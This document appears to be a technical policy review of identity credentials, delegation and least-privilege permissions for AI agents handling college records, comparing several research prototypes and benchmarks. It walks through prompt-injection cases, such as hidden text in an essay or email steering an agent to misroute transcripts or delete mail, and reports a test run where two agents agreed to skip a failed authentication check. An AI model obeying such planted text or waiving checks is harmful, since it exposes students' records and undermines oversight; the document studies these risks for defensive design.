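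Suppose Hadley hires a contractor to collect documents, and a thief steals the contractor's key. The thief could try to add a link to the chain. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record the hand-over of a task. In two of them, only the receiving party authorises the link, so the thief could invent a task from Hadley. The third also requires Hadley's signature, which the thief doesn't have.

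### What the prototypes measured

Xu and colleagues' AgentDID system gives each agent a DID on a blockchain and two pairs of keys. The agent uses one pair for daily work, and its controller uses the other to change the DID document. Before signing a credential, the issuer tests the agent's claims about itself by checking who created it, sending trial requests to its tools and running standard benchmarks. To confirm the underlying model, the issuer sends a fresh prompt and checks the response for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's maker has built into the model's text.

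When two agents meet, one verifies the other's credentials and then sets it a small task with a deadline. In the experiments, the task was to summarise a text in one sentence, look up the current time and compute a hash. Both agents also hash their conversation and compare the results to check that neither has lost part of it.

The team ran AgentDID on one virtual machine, with Qwen language models and Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Across 100 registrations, each took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at the main network's average prices. The team then ran between one and fifty pairs of agents at once. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the small task took about as long. The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds however many pairs were running. At fifty pairs, the system completed 3.25 procedures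 per second, fairly close to the 3.7 it would complete if the pairs did not slow one another down.

A wait of 13.5 seconds hardly matters for a transcript. It matters more that the experiments measured speed and did not test resistance to attack. The argument for AgentDID's security is mathematical and assumes that issuers and controllers set up identities and credentials correctly. The small task is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent could forward it to a more capable program and return the answer as its own.

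Saavedra Martinez tested delegation grants with 1,200 synthetic requests and chains of up to three grants. The average request took 58.6 milliseconds, and each extra grant added about 14. An optional check of the chain against a simulated blockchain added about 24 milliseconds on average. In separate tests, the verifier rejected forged signatures and widened scopes.

The figure is far below AgentDID's 6.5 seconds largely because everything ran offline on one machine, with no real ledger to wait for. The prototype also used a placeholder for one type of signature check, and nobody outside the project has reviewed its security. Its tests show that the rules can run as ordinary software and that longer chains need not be slow, but they give little indication of how well two colleges' systems would work together.

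Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built two groups of agents on different software and had them authenticate each other. They also let the language models run the procedure from written instructions. With GPT-4.1, authentication between groups nearly always succeeded, but agents often failed to obtain credentials inside one of the groups. Models lost track of data they had already received, and some altered a credential while copying it, which invalidated its signature. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough.

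Those models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but the last failure still shows why the model should not run the procedure. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into fixed code, where the enforcement point belongs in any case.

### What a valid credential proves

If every check passes, Larkfield knows that Hadley issued the credential, that the sender holds the agent's key, and that Ruth and Hadley delegated the authority the agent is using. It also knows whom to hold responsible. South and colleagues connect this to the law of agency, under which a principal can be bound by what an agent reasonably appears to have authority to do. They cite a case that Air Canada lost after arguing that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A signed grant lets Larkfield check the agent's authority instead of relying on appearances.

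These checks don't show that the agent is behaving well. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an agent's credentials stay valid after a prompt injection takes control of it. If hidden text in an applicant's essay causes Hadley's agent to request that transcripts be sent to another address, the request still passes all of Larkfield's checks. Larkfield can protect itself by sending the transcript only to an address Ruth named in her grant.

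A credential, like an account, also stays valid when the model behind it changes. AgentDID's issuer checks for the watermark only when it issues the credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters in the DID document, so that any change to the model would invalidate its identity. But Larkfield can't inspect a model on Hadley's servers, so it would need evidence from secure hardware that reports what code is running. Even this evidence would not reveal an injection, because a hijacked agent runs the same code as before.

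Copies of the agent can also share one credential, including copies run by someone who stole the key. Secure hardware makes copying harder, but Otsuka and colleagues do not consider the problem solved.

### The reply from those who prefer existing standards

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) attributes many of the current risks to how organisations decide whom to trust. They keep informal lists of approved partners, register keys by hand and revoke access slowly. A new kind of credential would not fix any of these practices. A fraudster can create a DID in a few minutes, call it "Hadley Graduate School" and sign a credential with it. The signature will verify, so only Larkfield's list of trusted issuers would prevent the credential from being accepted.

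Someone has to maintain that list. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open how to identify trustworthy issuers and what law would let others rely on them, though they think the European Union's rules for listing trusted issuers could be adapted. Otsuka and colleagues say that decentralized identifiers (DIDs) still need central bodies to run registries and revocation lists. A small college that can't afford to take part would have its agents shut out, however well it ran them.

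The OpenID Foundation offers its own OpenID Federation standard for this job. A body that both colleges trust, such as an association of colleges, would sign a statement listing each member's keys and what that member may vouch for. Larkfield could then check Hadley's keys automatically, and Hadley could replace them without writing to every other college. This is a good way to vouch for issuers, and it would work for verifiable credentials as well as OAuth tokens.

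Revocation is harder for credentials that last for months. South and colleagues acknowledge that OpenID Connect has well-tested software for revocation, while verifiable credentials need more work to support it at scale. SpruceID's solution is a status list, which the issuer publishes with an entry for each credential. Larkfield downloads the whole list and looks up the entry for Hadley's agent, so Hadley doesn't learn which credential Larkfield is checking. But if Larkfield downloads the list once a day, a revoked agent could keep working for up to a day. If Larkfield insists on a fresh list for every request, it must refuse genuine requests whenever Hadley's server is down.

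The proposals are also new. Surapani and colleagues warn that narrowing at each step is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Narrowing also depends on a common vocabulary. If Ruth grants "enrolment dates" and Hadley's system labels them "attendance history", Larkfield's software can't determine whether the second grant is narrower than the first.

South and colleagues suggest a way around this for agents from different organisations. The first agent describes its limits in plain language, and the second replies with a precise list of the data it would read. The user or the first agent then approves the list. If the first agent approves it, one model is checking another. For transcripts, it would be safer for colleges to agree on a dozen terms in advance.

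The two sides overlap. South and colleagues built their scheme on OpenID Connect and expect most organisations to combine the two approaches. Tobin South is also the first author of the OpenID Foundation's paper on agent identity. SpruceID supports OpenID's protocols for presenting verifiable credentials. The OpenID Foundation concedes that existing standards only partly solve the problems of agents crossing organisational boundaries, and that existing tokens do not cleanly record the origin of a request that has been handed over several times.

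The remaining dispute is whether the agent should carry its permissions as signed documents or the two colleges' sign-on services should arrange access between themselves. The second option looks sufficient for one request from Hadley to Larkfield, because Ruth can sign in at Larkfield and record her consent there, and Hadley's service can vouch for its agent. The case for signed documents gets stronger when a request passes through a contractor and then the contractor's agent, since Larkfield may have no connection with either.

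### A trial between colleges

SpruceID asked NIST to set up a demonstration in which an agent works across many outside organisations, and to compare OAuth delegation with credential-based permissions. Transcripts would suit such a trial because colleges already exchange them and can use transcripts for invented students.

Six colleges could take part, including at least one small college without identity specialists. Each would handle the same requests twice, once with OAuth and OpenID Federation and once with verifiable credentials and delegation grants. Both systems should use the same list of trusted issuers and run their checks in fixed code. Otherwise, the results would mostly reflect differences in the issuer lists and how the checks were run. Some requests should come directly from the receiving college and others through two or three intermediaries.

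The organisers would mix in bad requests: one from a false college, one that replays an earlier package, one with a widened scope, one using a key stolen from a contractor, and one from an agent whose owner had revoked it an hour earlier. They would record how many of these each system let through and how many genuine requests it refused, including while one college's server was offline. They would also measure how long after a revocation it took for every college to refuse the agent, and how many staff hours it took to add a seventh college. Someone who had not seen the requests would then try to work out from the logs who had authorised each one. The comparison can leave out prompt injection, because a hijacked agent with valid authority would pass both sets of checks.

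Colleges would have little reason to adopt a second system if OAuth with federation stopped the same bad requests as the grants, even when those requests came through intermediaries. The extra work would be justified for requests handed over two or more times if OAuth no longer showed who had authorised what and the grants still did. The two will probably do equally well on direct requests, which would favour the sign-on services that colleges already run.

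## The case for granting permissions task by task

The registrar's agent has permission to look up students, send transcripts and change enrolments, because over a year it will have to do all three. When it only has to send Ruth's transcript, it can still change anyone's enrolment. Supporters of task-by-task permissions argue that every fixed role has this fault, because a role has to cover every task the agent might get and is therefore too broad for the task it is doing.

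OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to software that approves or denies access requests, describes an approach in which an agent starts with no permissions and receives only those a given task requires. For example, the agent might get permission to create a ticket in project X, but not in every project.

Colleges have long accepted fixed roles like Birch's, but a fixed role is riskier for an agent because hidden text in a stranger's email can take control of it. Whoever wrote the text can then use everything the role permits. Surapani and colleagues would keep roles for broad entitlements and decide whether to allow each call within them.

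Larkfield already grants permissions task by task for transcripts. Birch confirms a form, and his token covers one student and one school. It is harder to set equally tight limits for tasks that have no form.

### Five levels of narrowing

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at five levels. The fifth covers sub-agents, which an agent launches to do part of its work.

| Level | What it limits | Example: sending Ruth's transcript |
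|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | The agent sees the lookup and transcript tools, but not the enrolment tool. |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | The agent can't call the transcript tool until it has checked for holds. |
| Argument | The record, recipient or amount in the call | The student must be number 20418 and the recipient must be Hadley. |
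| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | The holds check returns yes or no, not the sum Ruth owes. |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A helper that formats the transcript can't send it. |

The first two levels would not stop the attack that uses a hidden paragraph to request twenty students' records. The agent needs the transcript tool and calls it at the right step, so only the arguments are wrong. Many systems still use only the first level, which Surapani and colleagues criticise because it does not limit what each visible tool can do.

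Birch's token is valid for five minutes, but sending a transcript takes seconds. A hijacked agent could use the remaining time to send Hadley the same transcript again. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting the number of uses as well as setting an expiry time.

### How MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions

Granting permissions task by task requires working out which permissions each task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MiniScope* against leaving this to a language model, which can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack. Their system, also called MiniScope, uses fixed code to calculate the required permissions. It sits between the agent and services such as Gmail or Slack and holds the user's real credentials so that the agent never sees them.

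MiniScope first builds a hierarchy of each service's scopes. It uses the official documentation to list the methods each scope permits. A method is a single operation, such as reading a message. If scope B permits all of scope A's methods and more, B goes above A. If several scopes could go directly above A, MiniScope picks the one with the fewest methods. It merges scopes that permit exactly the same methods.

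Scope names are a poor guide to this order. Zhu and colleagues found that in Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events permits more methods than the scope for reading events, even though it sounds narrower.

When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to call. The obvious next step is to take the narrowest scope for each method and combine them. This can grant too much when a method appears in several branches of the hierarchy, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods do. MiniScope instead solves an integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which software chooses whole numbers that minimise a total while meeting certain conditions:

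minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, over all scopes v in V

subject to Σ xᵥ ≥ 1, over all v with subtree(v) ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅, for each call i

V is the set of the service's scopes, and xᵥ is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 otherwise. Sᵢ is the set of scopes that permit call i, and subtree(v) is v together with every scope below it. The condition requires at least one selected scope to permit each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

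Suppose that Doyle asks the agent to send Ruth's transcript. The plan has three calls: find the student, view holds and send the transcript. Larkfield's SIS offers five scopes:

| Scope | Variable | Methods it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| directory.read | d | find student, view address | 2 |
| fees.read | f | view holds, view fees | 2 |
| transcript.send | t | find student, view holds, send transcript | 3 |
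| enrolment.change | e | find student, view enrolment, change enrolment | 3 |
| registrar.all | r | all seven methods above | 7 |

In the hierarchy, registrar.all is at the top and the other four are directly below it. The problem becomes:

minimise 2d + 2f + 3t + 3e + 7r

subject to

- d + t + e + r ≥ 1 (find student)
- f + t + r ≥ 1 (view holds)
- t + r ≥ 1 (send transcript)

The last condition requires t or r to be 1. Setting t to 1 adds 3 to the total and also meets the first two conditions, while setting r to 1 adds 7. Any further scope would increase the total, so the answer is transcript.send alone.

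The obvious method would have been to grant the agent `directory.read` to find the student, `fees.read` to view holds and `transcript.send` to send the transcript. Those permissions would also have let it read addresses and fee balances, which it didn't need for this task.

Suppose Doyle then asks the agent, in the same session, to move Ruth to another lab section. MiniScope keeps t at 1 because Doyle has already granted that scope, and solves the problem again with the new calls. The least-privilege addition that covers them is enrolment.change, so MiniScope asks Doyle to approve only that scope.

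The cost function is crude: it would assign a cost of 1 to a scope that only permits deleting student records, less than to a scope that permits two harmless lookups. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute their own costs, and a college should do so, with high costs for anything that changes a grade or sends a record outside the college.

### What MiniScope asks the user

If the plan needs a scope that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope shows the user the service's description of that scope and offers four choices: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. It then gives the agent a session token. For each call, MiniScope checks the permissions behind that token and, if they cover the call, forwards it with the user's real credentials attached.

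Zhu and colleagues give an example of an attack this can stop. A user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night and grants it permission to read her mail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope has to request permission to send and delete messages. The user never asked for a deletion, so she can refuse.

Doyle's refusal depends on her reading the question. MiniScope also does not protect against an attack that stays within a scope she has already granted, including one that calls the same tool with different arguments. The twenty transcripts all fall under transcript.send, so she would see no new question after the first. Zhu and colleagues suggest limiting permissions to particular recipients as an extension, but leave this out of the basic design because users might tire of the extra questions and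 approve everything.

### What the evaluation measured

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services with 32 to 247 methods each. A language model wrote the requests, since real users' requests are private. They compared MiniScope with an agent that had no controls and with one that used a separate language model to choose the scopes.

MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the time a request took, not counting the time users spent answering questions. For tasks across several services, the average rose from 4.91 seconds to 5.23. When a language model chose the scopes, the average was 20.5 seconds and each request cost about six cents more.

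The language models also chose worse. Commercial models found the smallest sufficient set for 70 to 83 per cent of requests, and open-source models for 20 to 34 per cent. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the calculation is exact and runs on an ordinary computer, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

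Zhu and colleagues ran the calculation on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It was advertised as only reading emails, but its permissions also let it change and delete them. The comparison is useful to colleges because anyone can run it on a vendor's product before signing a contract.

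To estimate the burden on users, the team simulated three months of requests to Gmail. The simulated users had to confirm something on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A security-conscious user answered about a quarter as many questions as they would have under a system that asks about each method separately.

The evaluation shows that the calculation is fast and produces smaller sets of permissions than a model does. It does not show how much harm those smaller sets prevent, because it did not include attacks. It also did not count how many tasks the agent finished.

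### AgenTRIM: new limits at every step

MiniScope relies on a plan, but an agent often changes its plan as it reads. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) resets the limits at each step. Before deployment, it reads the agent's code and runs the agent in a test environment to find out which tools the agent really has. It then labels each tool low-risk if it only reads and high-risk if it changes something.

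At each step the agent proposes one or more tool calls. If all the calls use low-risk tools, the agent can use any low-risk tool. If all use high-risk tools, it can use only the ones it proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, the agent gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk calls again later. A separate model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It sees only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. A model writes that summary partly from what the tools returned, so the summary could still contain hostile text.

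Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with hostile instructions planted in the data. AgenTRIM cut the success rate of the benchmark's most effective attack from 24.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Without an attack, it raised the share of tasks completed from 71.1 per cent to 77.1 per cent. This rise, surprising for a security measure, probably occurred because the progress summaries discouraged the agent from calling the same tool repeatedly, since completion fell sharply when the team removed them. Tasks took about 1.8 times as long and cost about twice as much.

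Most of the remaining successes came from one attack that told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM treated this as low-risk because the agent only reads the site, and the attack worked about half the time. A college would have the same problem with student records, where harm often comes from someone reading them. Betser and colleagues accept that an organisation may need to label some reading tools high-risk. But when they labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks, so Larkfield would have to pick out the sensitive lookups one by one.

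### Progent: written rules for each call

Progent, a system by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, checks every tool call while the agent runs against rules about tool names and arguments, according to Surapani and colleagues. A rule can allow a call, refuse it or substitute another action. At Larkfield, a rule could allow the transcript tool only when the recipient is on a list of known schools.

Zhu and colleagues point out that writing these rules takes expertise. Progent can have a language model write them for each task, but then the protection depends on a model's judgement again.

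Betser and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks but also clearly reduced the number of tasks completed. Their comparison is rough because they could not reproduce Progent and took its results from another group's paper. The baselines also differed: without any defence, 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded against the agent used to test Progent, compared with 24.3 per cent against theirs.

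### PAuth: the task as the permission

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose using the user's written task as the permission. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't alter it, and every service involved receives a copy. Each service uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program. Fixed code then derives a "slice" from the program, which specifies the calls the service should accept and their arguments.

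In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase can't know the right amount in advance. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed envelope that records the value and how Citi produced it. The agent passes the envelope to Chase. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

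Sharma and colleagues argue that Rich Authorization Requests, the extension behind the authorization_details field in Birch's token, can't do this. The field needs actual values when the user gives permission, so a task with many steps would require a separate approval for each step. That criticism is fair for the credit card payment, but Birch's form for Ruth's transcript already contains the student and the school, so the field does the same job much more simply. PAuth would help more with a request such as "send the transcript to the school on Ruth's consent form", where the SIS could require a value signed by the system that stores the forms.

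The team built a benchmark from AgentDojo and some new shopping tasks. It has 100 tasks and 634 calls that depart from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls by referring them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without questions to the user when they stated every detail, but only 71 did in their original wording.

The researchers made the 634 calls directly instead of waiting for an attack to mislead an agent. This is a strict test of the checking software because the result doesn't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. The test doesn't measure how often busy users would approve a bad call when PAuth prompted them to review it. Translating a task into code cost $0.002 to $0.038, and every service has to do its own translation.

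PAuth also requires each participating service to receive the whole task. If Birch mentions Ruth's medical leave in his request, that detail goes to all of them.

### When the task is unclear

The instruction "Send Ruth's transcript to Hadley" doesn't specify whether she wants the official version or which office should receive it. Surapani and colleagues warn that software may set the wrong limits for such a task. The PAuth benchmark has similar cases, including one in which a user asks the agent to update next month's rent payment without giving the new amount.

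Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. Under ordinary OAuth scopes, even a clear request to pay Bob $100 gives the agent permission to pay anyone any amount. For unclear requests, they suggest having the agent restate the task and the user confirm it.

Clear wording does nothing to narrow a permission's scope, but PAuth can set precise limits only for a task that somebody has stated precisely. The researchers rewrote 29 tasks to get their perfect score, and at a college that work would fall to staff or to the agent. Using a form with a required field for each missing detail takes less work.

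### When the request itself is hostile

A manipulated request can include more than the user intended, and software that grants each task the permissions it needs will then grant too much. MiniScope is open to this because it calculates permissions from a plan that the agent wrote after reading untrusted text. It relies on asking the user to approve the permissions for protection.

PAuth does better here because the services work from the text the user signed and never read the email or web page that misled the agent. It is weaker when a task refers to something in a file, because the agent may look up the answer and insert it into the task before the user signs. A hostile file could then supply the wrong address. PAuth's design has the agent highlight the inserted text, and its security assumes that users review every task carefully.

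Neither system helps much when the request comes from a stranger. An email in the registrar's shared mailbox is both the task and the untrusted text, so permissions that match the task exactly will allow whatever the sender asks for. Birch still has to confirm such requests first.

For the same reason, task permissions should operate inside the fixed limits on accounts and not replace them. Sharma and colleagues separate the two with an example. An administrator may cap an agent's payments at $500, but that doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. The cap limits every task, and the request limits this one. In the notation used earlier for the agent's account A and the person's account P, the agent should be able to do only

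A ∩ P ∩ T

where T is the set of operations that the task needs. If an attacker manages to widen T, the agent still can't exceed A or P.

### When the software refuses legitimate work

Tighter limits also block more legitimate work. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that mistakes in access rules can break an agent's functions as well as open security holes. A student is harmed if her transcript misses a deadline because the software misread her request.

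Sharma and colleagues answer that PAuth's mistakes are nearly always the safer kind. It accepts only what the slice permits, so a bad translation usually leads to an extra question for the user rather than an unauthorised payment. A bad call would get through only if the faulty code happened to match the attacker's recipient and amount.

But extra questions interrupt staff. If the registrar's agent handled 200 requests a week and MiniScope's Gmail figures held, staff would answer questions on between 36 and 120 of them. Many would choose "always allow" to get on with their work. In the simulation, the user who always did this answered questions on only the first few requests. After that, the agent had every permission it would need, so it effectively had a fixed role again.

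Larkfield could avoid much of this by deciding the permissions for its common tasks in advance. The registrar's office might have a dozen kinds of request, each with its own form and its own short list of permitted calls. As with the transcript form, no model would have to interpret the request, and Birch would answer no questions beyond the form. This wouldn't work for an agent that takes on any task its user can think of, which is where MiniScope and PAuth are most useful. The tutor has only a handful of tools, so it can keep a fixed list.

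### Missing measurements

Surapani and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems. They want researchers to report wrong refusals, the burden on users, delay, fit with existing sign-in systems and the quality of the audit record, as well as the attacks stopped. No one has published results on all of these measures for any of the four systems, or run all four with the same model on the same tasks.

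The published results may also overstate the benefit for current models, which resist prompt injection much better than GPT-4o did. In AgenTRIM's tests, the gain was largest for Llama 3.3, the model that was easiest to fool, with attack success falling from 49.2 per cent to 4.3 per cent. An agent that rarely falls for attacks has less to gain, but limiting its permissions would still contain the damage from successful attacks and ordinary mistakes.

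Newer benchmarks cover some of the gaps. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) studies how models choose among tools and lists several of these benchmarks. Ajar measures how much privilege a defence leaves open, which is closer to what a college needs to know than the share of known attacks that failed. GrantBox measures how agents misuse privileges under attack.

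A college can collect the most useful missing figures itself. For a month, Larkfield could run the task limits alongside the registrar's agent without enforcing them, and record each call they would have blocked. Birch would mark which of those calls were legitimate. The college would then know how many legitimate requests the limits would have held up, how many questions staff would have had to answer, and which of the agent's standing permissions nobody had needed. It could remove those permissions straight away, whatever it decided about the rest.

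## The case for limiting the data each agent receives

Task-by-task permissions control which calls an agent can make, but a permitted call may still return far more data than the task requires. If the tutor fetches Ruth's profile to explain a mark, it may also get her email address, her other courses and her request for extra time in exams. Some people who work on education software would prefer the college to decide which facts each situation requires and send the agent only those.

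The fullest version of this view is 1EdTech's *Principles of a Trusted portable learning context*, a draft open for public comment in 2026. 1EdTech is the standards body behind LTI, which connects outside teaching tools to an LMS. 1EdTech objects to the usual practice of giving a vendor's product one account for the whole college. Once the college installs the product, the vendor can get "all the data" and is responsible for limiting what it takes.

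### What 1EdTech proposes

A trusted portable learning context is a structured description of one learning situation at one moment. It covers who the learner is, what she is doing and why, which information is relevant, and what constraints apply. It takes a thin slice from many systems instead of a deep record from one, and it expires. The college would run a service that makes a new one whenever an agent needs it. 1EdTech proposes six properties for that service:

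| Property | What the service would do |
|---|---|
| Consent | Release only what the college's policy permits for this agent and this purpose |
| Sovereignty | Enforce that policy at the source, without leaving the decision to a vendor or a model |
| Provenance | Sign the context when the stakes justify it, so that a recipient can check where it came from |
| Realtime | Use current data, not last night's copy |
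| Querying | Let the agent state its purpose and what it needs, instead of sending a fixed package |
| Composition | Combine facts from several systems into one description |

A companion brief, 1EdTech's *Trusted Portable Learning Context*, places the first three under a duty to protect the student and the other three under a duty to give whoever is helping her enough information. The first, "consent", is confusingly named, because it is a filter that applies the college's policy, with the student's preferences considered "where applicable". It would not replace Ruth's own consent to the release of her transcript.

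The draft is not binding, and 1EdTech presents the six properties as candidates for review. It has since released a slightly revised version, 1.0.1. In a July 2026 post, 1EdTech was still asking whether these were the right principles and what should happen when a tool requests more than a college allows. It promised a technical paper and hackathons for later in the year. The principles don't include a data format that Larkfield could write into a contract, so for now they are mainly useful for thinking about what an agent should receive.

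### Three views of one student

Suppose Ruth is preparing for her chemistry exam. Besides the tutor, Larkfield has a study planner that draws up a timetable for her and a statistics program that shows the instructor what the class finds difficult.

The tutor sends the context service a request that names Ruth, the course, the purpose and the facts it wants. The service checks who is asking, fetches the relevant facts from the LMS and the SIS, and combines them into what 1EdTech calls the canonical context. Fixed code then filters this into a separate version, or projection, for each recipient. Couper (2026), in *Trusted Portable Learning Context*, a set of slides by 1EdTech's chief architect, gives the example of three agents that receive full progress detail, progress indicators only, and anonymous aggregate data. At Larkfield, the three views might be:

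| Fact | Tutor | Study planner | Statistics program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code that stands for Ruth | A different code | Nothing |
| Titration lab | 13 out of 20, with comments | "Needs review" | Included in the class average |
| Exam date | 15 December | 15 December | Nothing |
| Extra time in exams | Nothing | 25 per cent | Nothing |

Ruth's unpaid fees would not be in the canonical context because the exam doesn't depend on them. A class average over three students reveals a good deal about each of them, so the college should set a minimum group size.

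The service can then sign each version so that a recipient can verify who compiled the context, from which sources, under which policy and when. 1EdTech's candidate method for signing is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for verifiable credentials. 1EdTech considers signing unnecessary for a low-risk assistant inside one LMS, but almost certainly worthwhile when one college relies on another's data for a decision about a credential. With an ordinary signature, the service has to filter the data before signing, because removing even one fact afterwards would invalidate it.

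That causes a problem when agents pass contexts to one another. In 1EdTech's example, a planning agent requests a context and hands it to a content agent, which hands it to a study-plan agent, so all three work from the same context. Couper describes this as avoiding both repeat queries and over-sharing. But if the study plan depends on Ruth's past results, the content agent gets them too, even if it only needs to find the right textbook chapter. A separate projection for each agent would avoid this but require two more requests to the service.

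Couper also argues that compiling a context once saves money. He cites research in which an agent's task used an average of 4.2 million tokens, the pieces of text that models process, compared with 3,400 for a chat. Agents use more partly because their software resends the whole context to the model on every turn. Since this happens even when the context is compiled only once, reducing the number of tokens resent requires a smaller context.

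### The Brandeis experiment

Sending an agent less data could make its answers worse. In *Minimizing Data Exposure in Higher Education LLM Applications*, Dong and Liebowitz tested this at Brandeis University with a simulated academic adviser.

They generated 150 fictional undergraduates in three runs of 50, with majors and class years that followed national statistics. Each record had seven fields: student number, name, email address, major, year, grade point average (GPA) and credits earned. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, acted as the adviser and judged whether each student was on course to finish within four years and whether a change of major was worth considering.

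Dong and Liebowitz compared two ways to give the model the data. In the full-record design, the application sent all seven fields with every question. In the per-field design, the model started with only the question and could call a separate MCP tool for each field. The server logged every call. The model could still have fetched all seven fields, so any reduction in the data it received came from which tools it called, not from a limit on its access.

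They scored the leakage for each answer as

LS = 3a + 2b + c

where a is the number of direct identifiers the model received (name, email address and student number), b is the number of academic figures (GPA and credits), and c is the number of general attributes (major and year). All seven fields give 9 + 4 + 2 = 15. The published averages add up both questions, so the maximum is 30, and the full-record design scores 30 by definition.

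Claude also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and relevance. It had the student's record, the question and both answers. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the scores.

| Measure, averaged over three runs | Full record | Per-field tools |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage over both questions (maximum 30) | 30 | 9.99 |
| Quality, "on track to graduate" (1 to 5) | 4.97 | 2.14 |
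| Quality, "change my major" (1 to 5) | 5.00 | 4.19 |
| Quality overall (1 to 5) | 4.98 | 3.16 |

The paper's abstract reports an overall drop from about 5.0 to 3.1, but the results differed considerably between the two questions. Advice about changing majors remained fairly good, while answers about graduation fell below the middle of the scale.

The leakage scores suggest that protecting privacy does not require giving up nearly two points of quality. The model never fetched an identifier. Leaving out the three identifiers lowers the leakage score from 30 to 12, which accounts for 18 points of the 20-point reduction, without removing anything either question needs. The other two points amount to one missing GPA or credit total per student, or two missing general attributes, across both questions. Dong and Liebowitz suspect that the missing facts made the graduation answers worse, but they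 have not confirmed it.

The experiment did not test the obvious compromise of always sending the four academic fields and never sending the identifiers. This would score 12 for leakage and would probably produce answers about as good as those from the full record, since the model would have every relevant fact. It is also close to 1EdTech's proposal, because a fixed policy would select the fields. The experiment is therefore better evidence against letting a model choose what to look up than against limiting its data.

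The quality scores are also less trustworthy than the leakage scores. One model wrote and judged all the answers, and no human advisers took part. The records did not list completed courses or degree requirements, so even an answer that scored 5 could not really establish whether a student was on track. Newer models would probably fetch the data they need more reliably.

### Choosing the fields

For each kind of question, Larkfield can go through the available fields and ask whether a different value would change the answer. Ruth's credit total affects whether she is on track to graduate, but her name does not. If the college wants the reply to greet her by name, the host program can add it after the model has finished. Code should supply the chosen fields every time, so that a good answer doesn't depend on the model requesting them.

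The SIS can replace some fields with a conclusion. Dong and Liebowitz suggest returning a GPA range, such as 3.0 to 3.5, or a short summary, such as "on track for graduation". The summary is useful because the SIS can check degree requirements exactly, while a model given the raw record might get them wrong. But an agent given only the GPA range can't determine whether Ruth qualifies for a scholarship that requires 3.2. The college has to collect the questions students ask before it decides how coarse the answers can be.

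The leakage score is useful for comparing two versions of the same tool, but a college should set its own weights. The formula treats leaking an email address as worse than leaking a GPA, and many students would disagree. It has no category for health or disability data. It also doesn't account for combinations of fields. In a small department, a student's major, year, exact GPA and credit total may identify her even without her name.

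### What the Canvas breach exposed

The breach of Canvas, a widely used learning management system, shows why the amount of data matters even when a college has been careful. Nobody has reported that an AI agent caused the breach.

On EdTech's *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response* describes the account of an attack that Instructure, which runs Canvas, gave its customers. On 22 April 2026 the attackers used a free teacher account to submit a support ticket containing hidden code. A customer service representative opened the ticket three days later, and the code ran inside the representative's signed-in session. Between 28 and 30 April the attackers used the representative's elevated access to extract data through Canvas's interfaces for other software. Like the hidden paragraph in the registrar's mailbox, the ticket let outsiders use an insider's access.

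According to Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026), the data exposed in the Canvas breach included usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages, but not coursework or passwords. The messages may be the most sensitive part. Trend Micro, which sells security software, notes in *What Is the Instructure Canvas Breach* that students use Canvas to request medical accommodations and talk privately with advisers.

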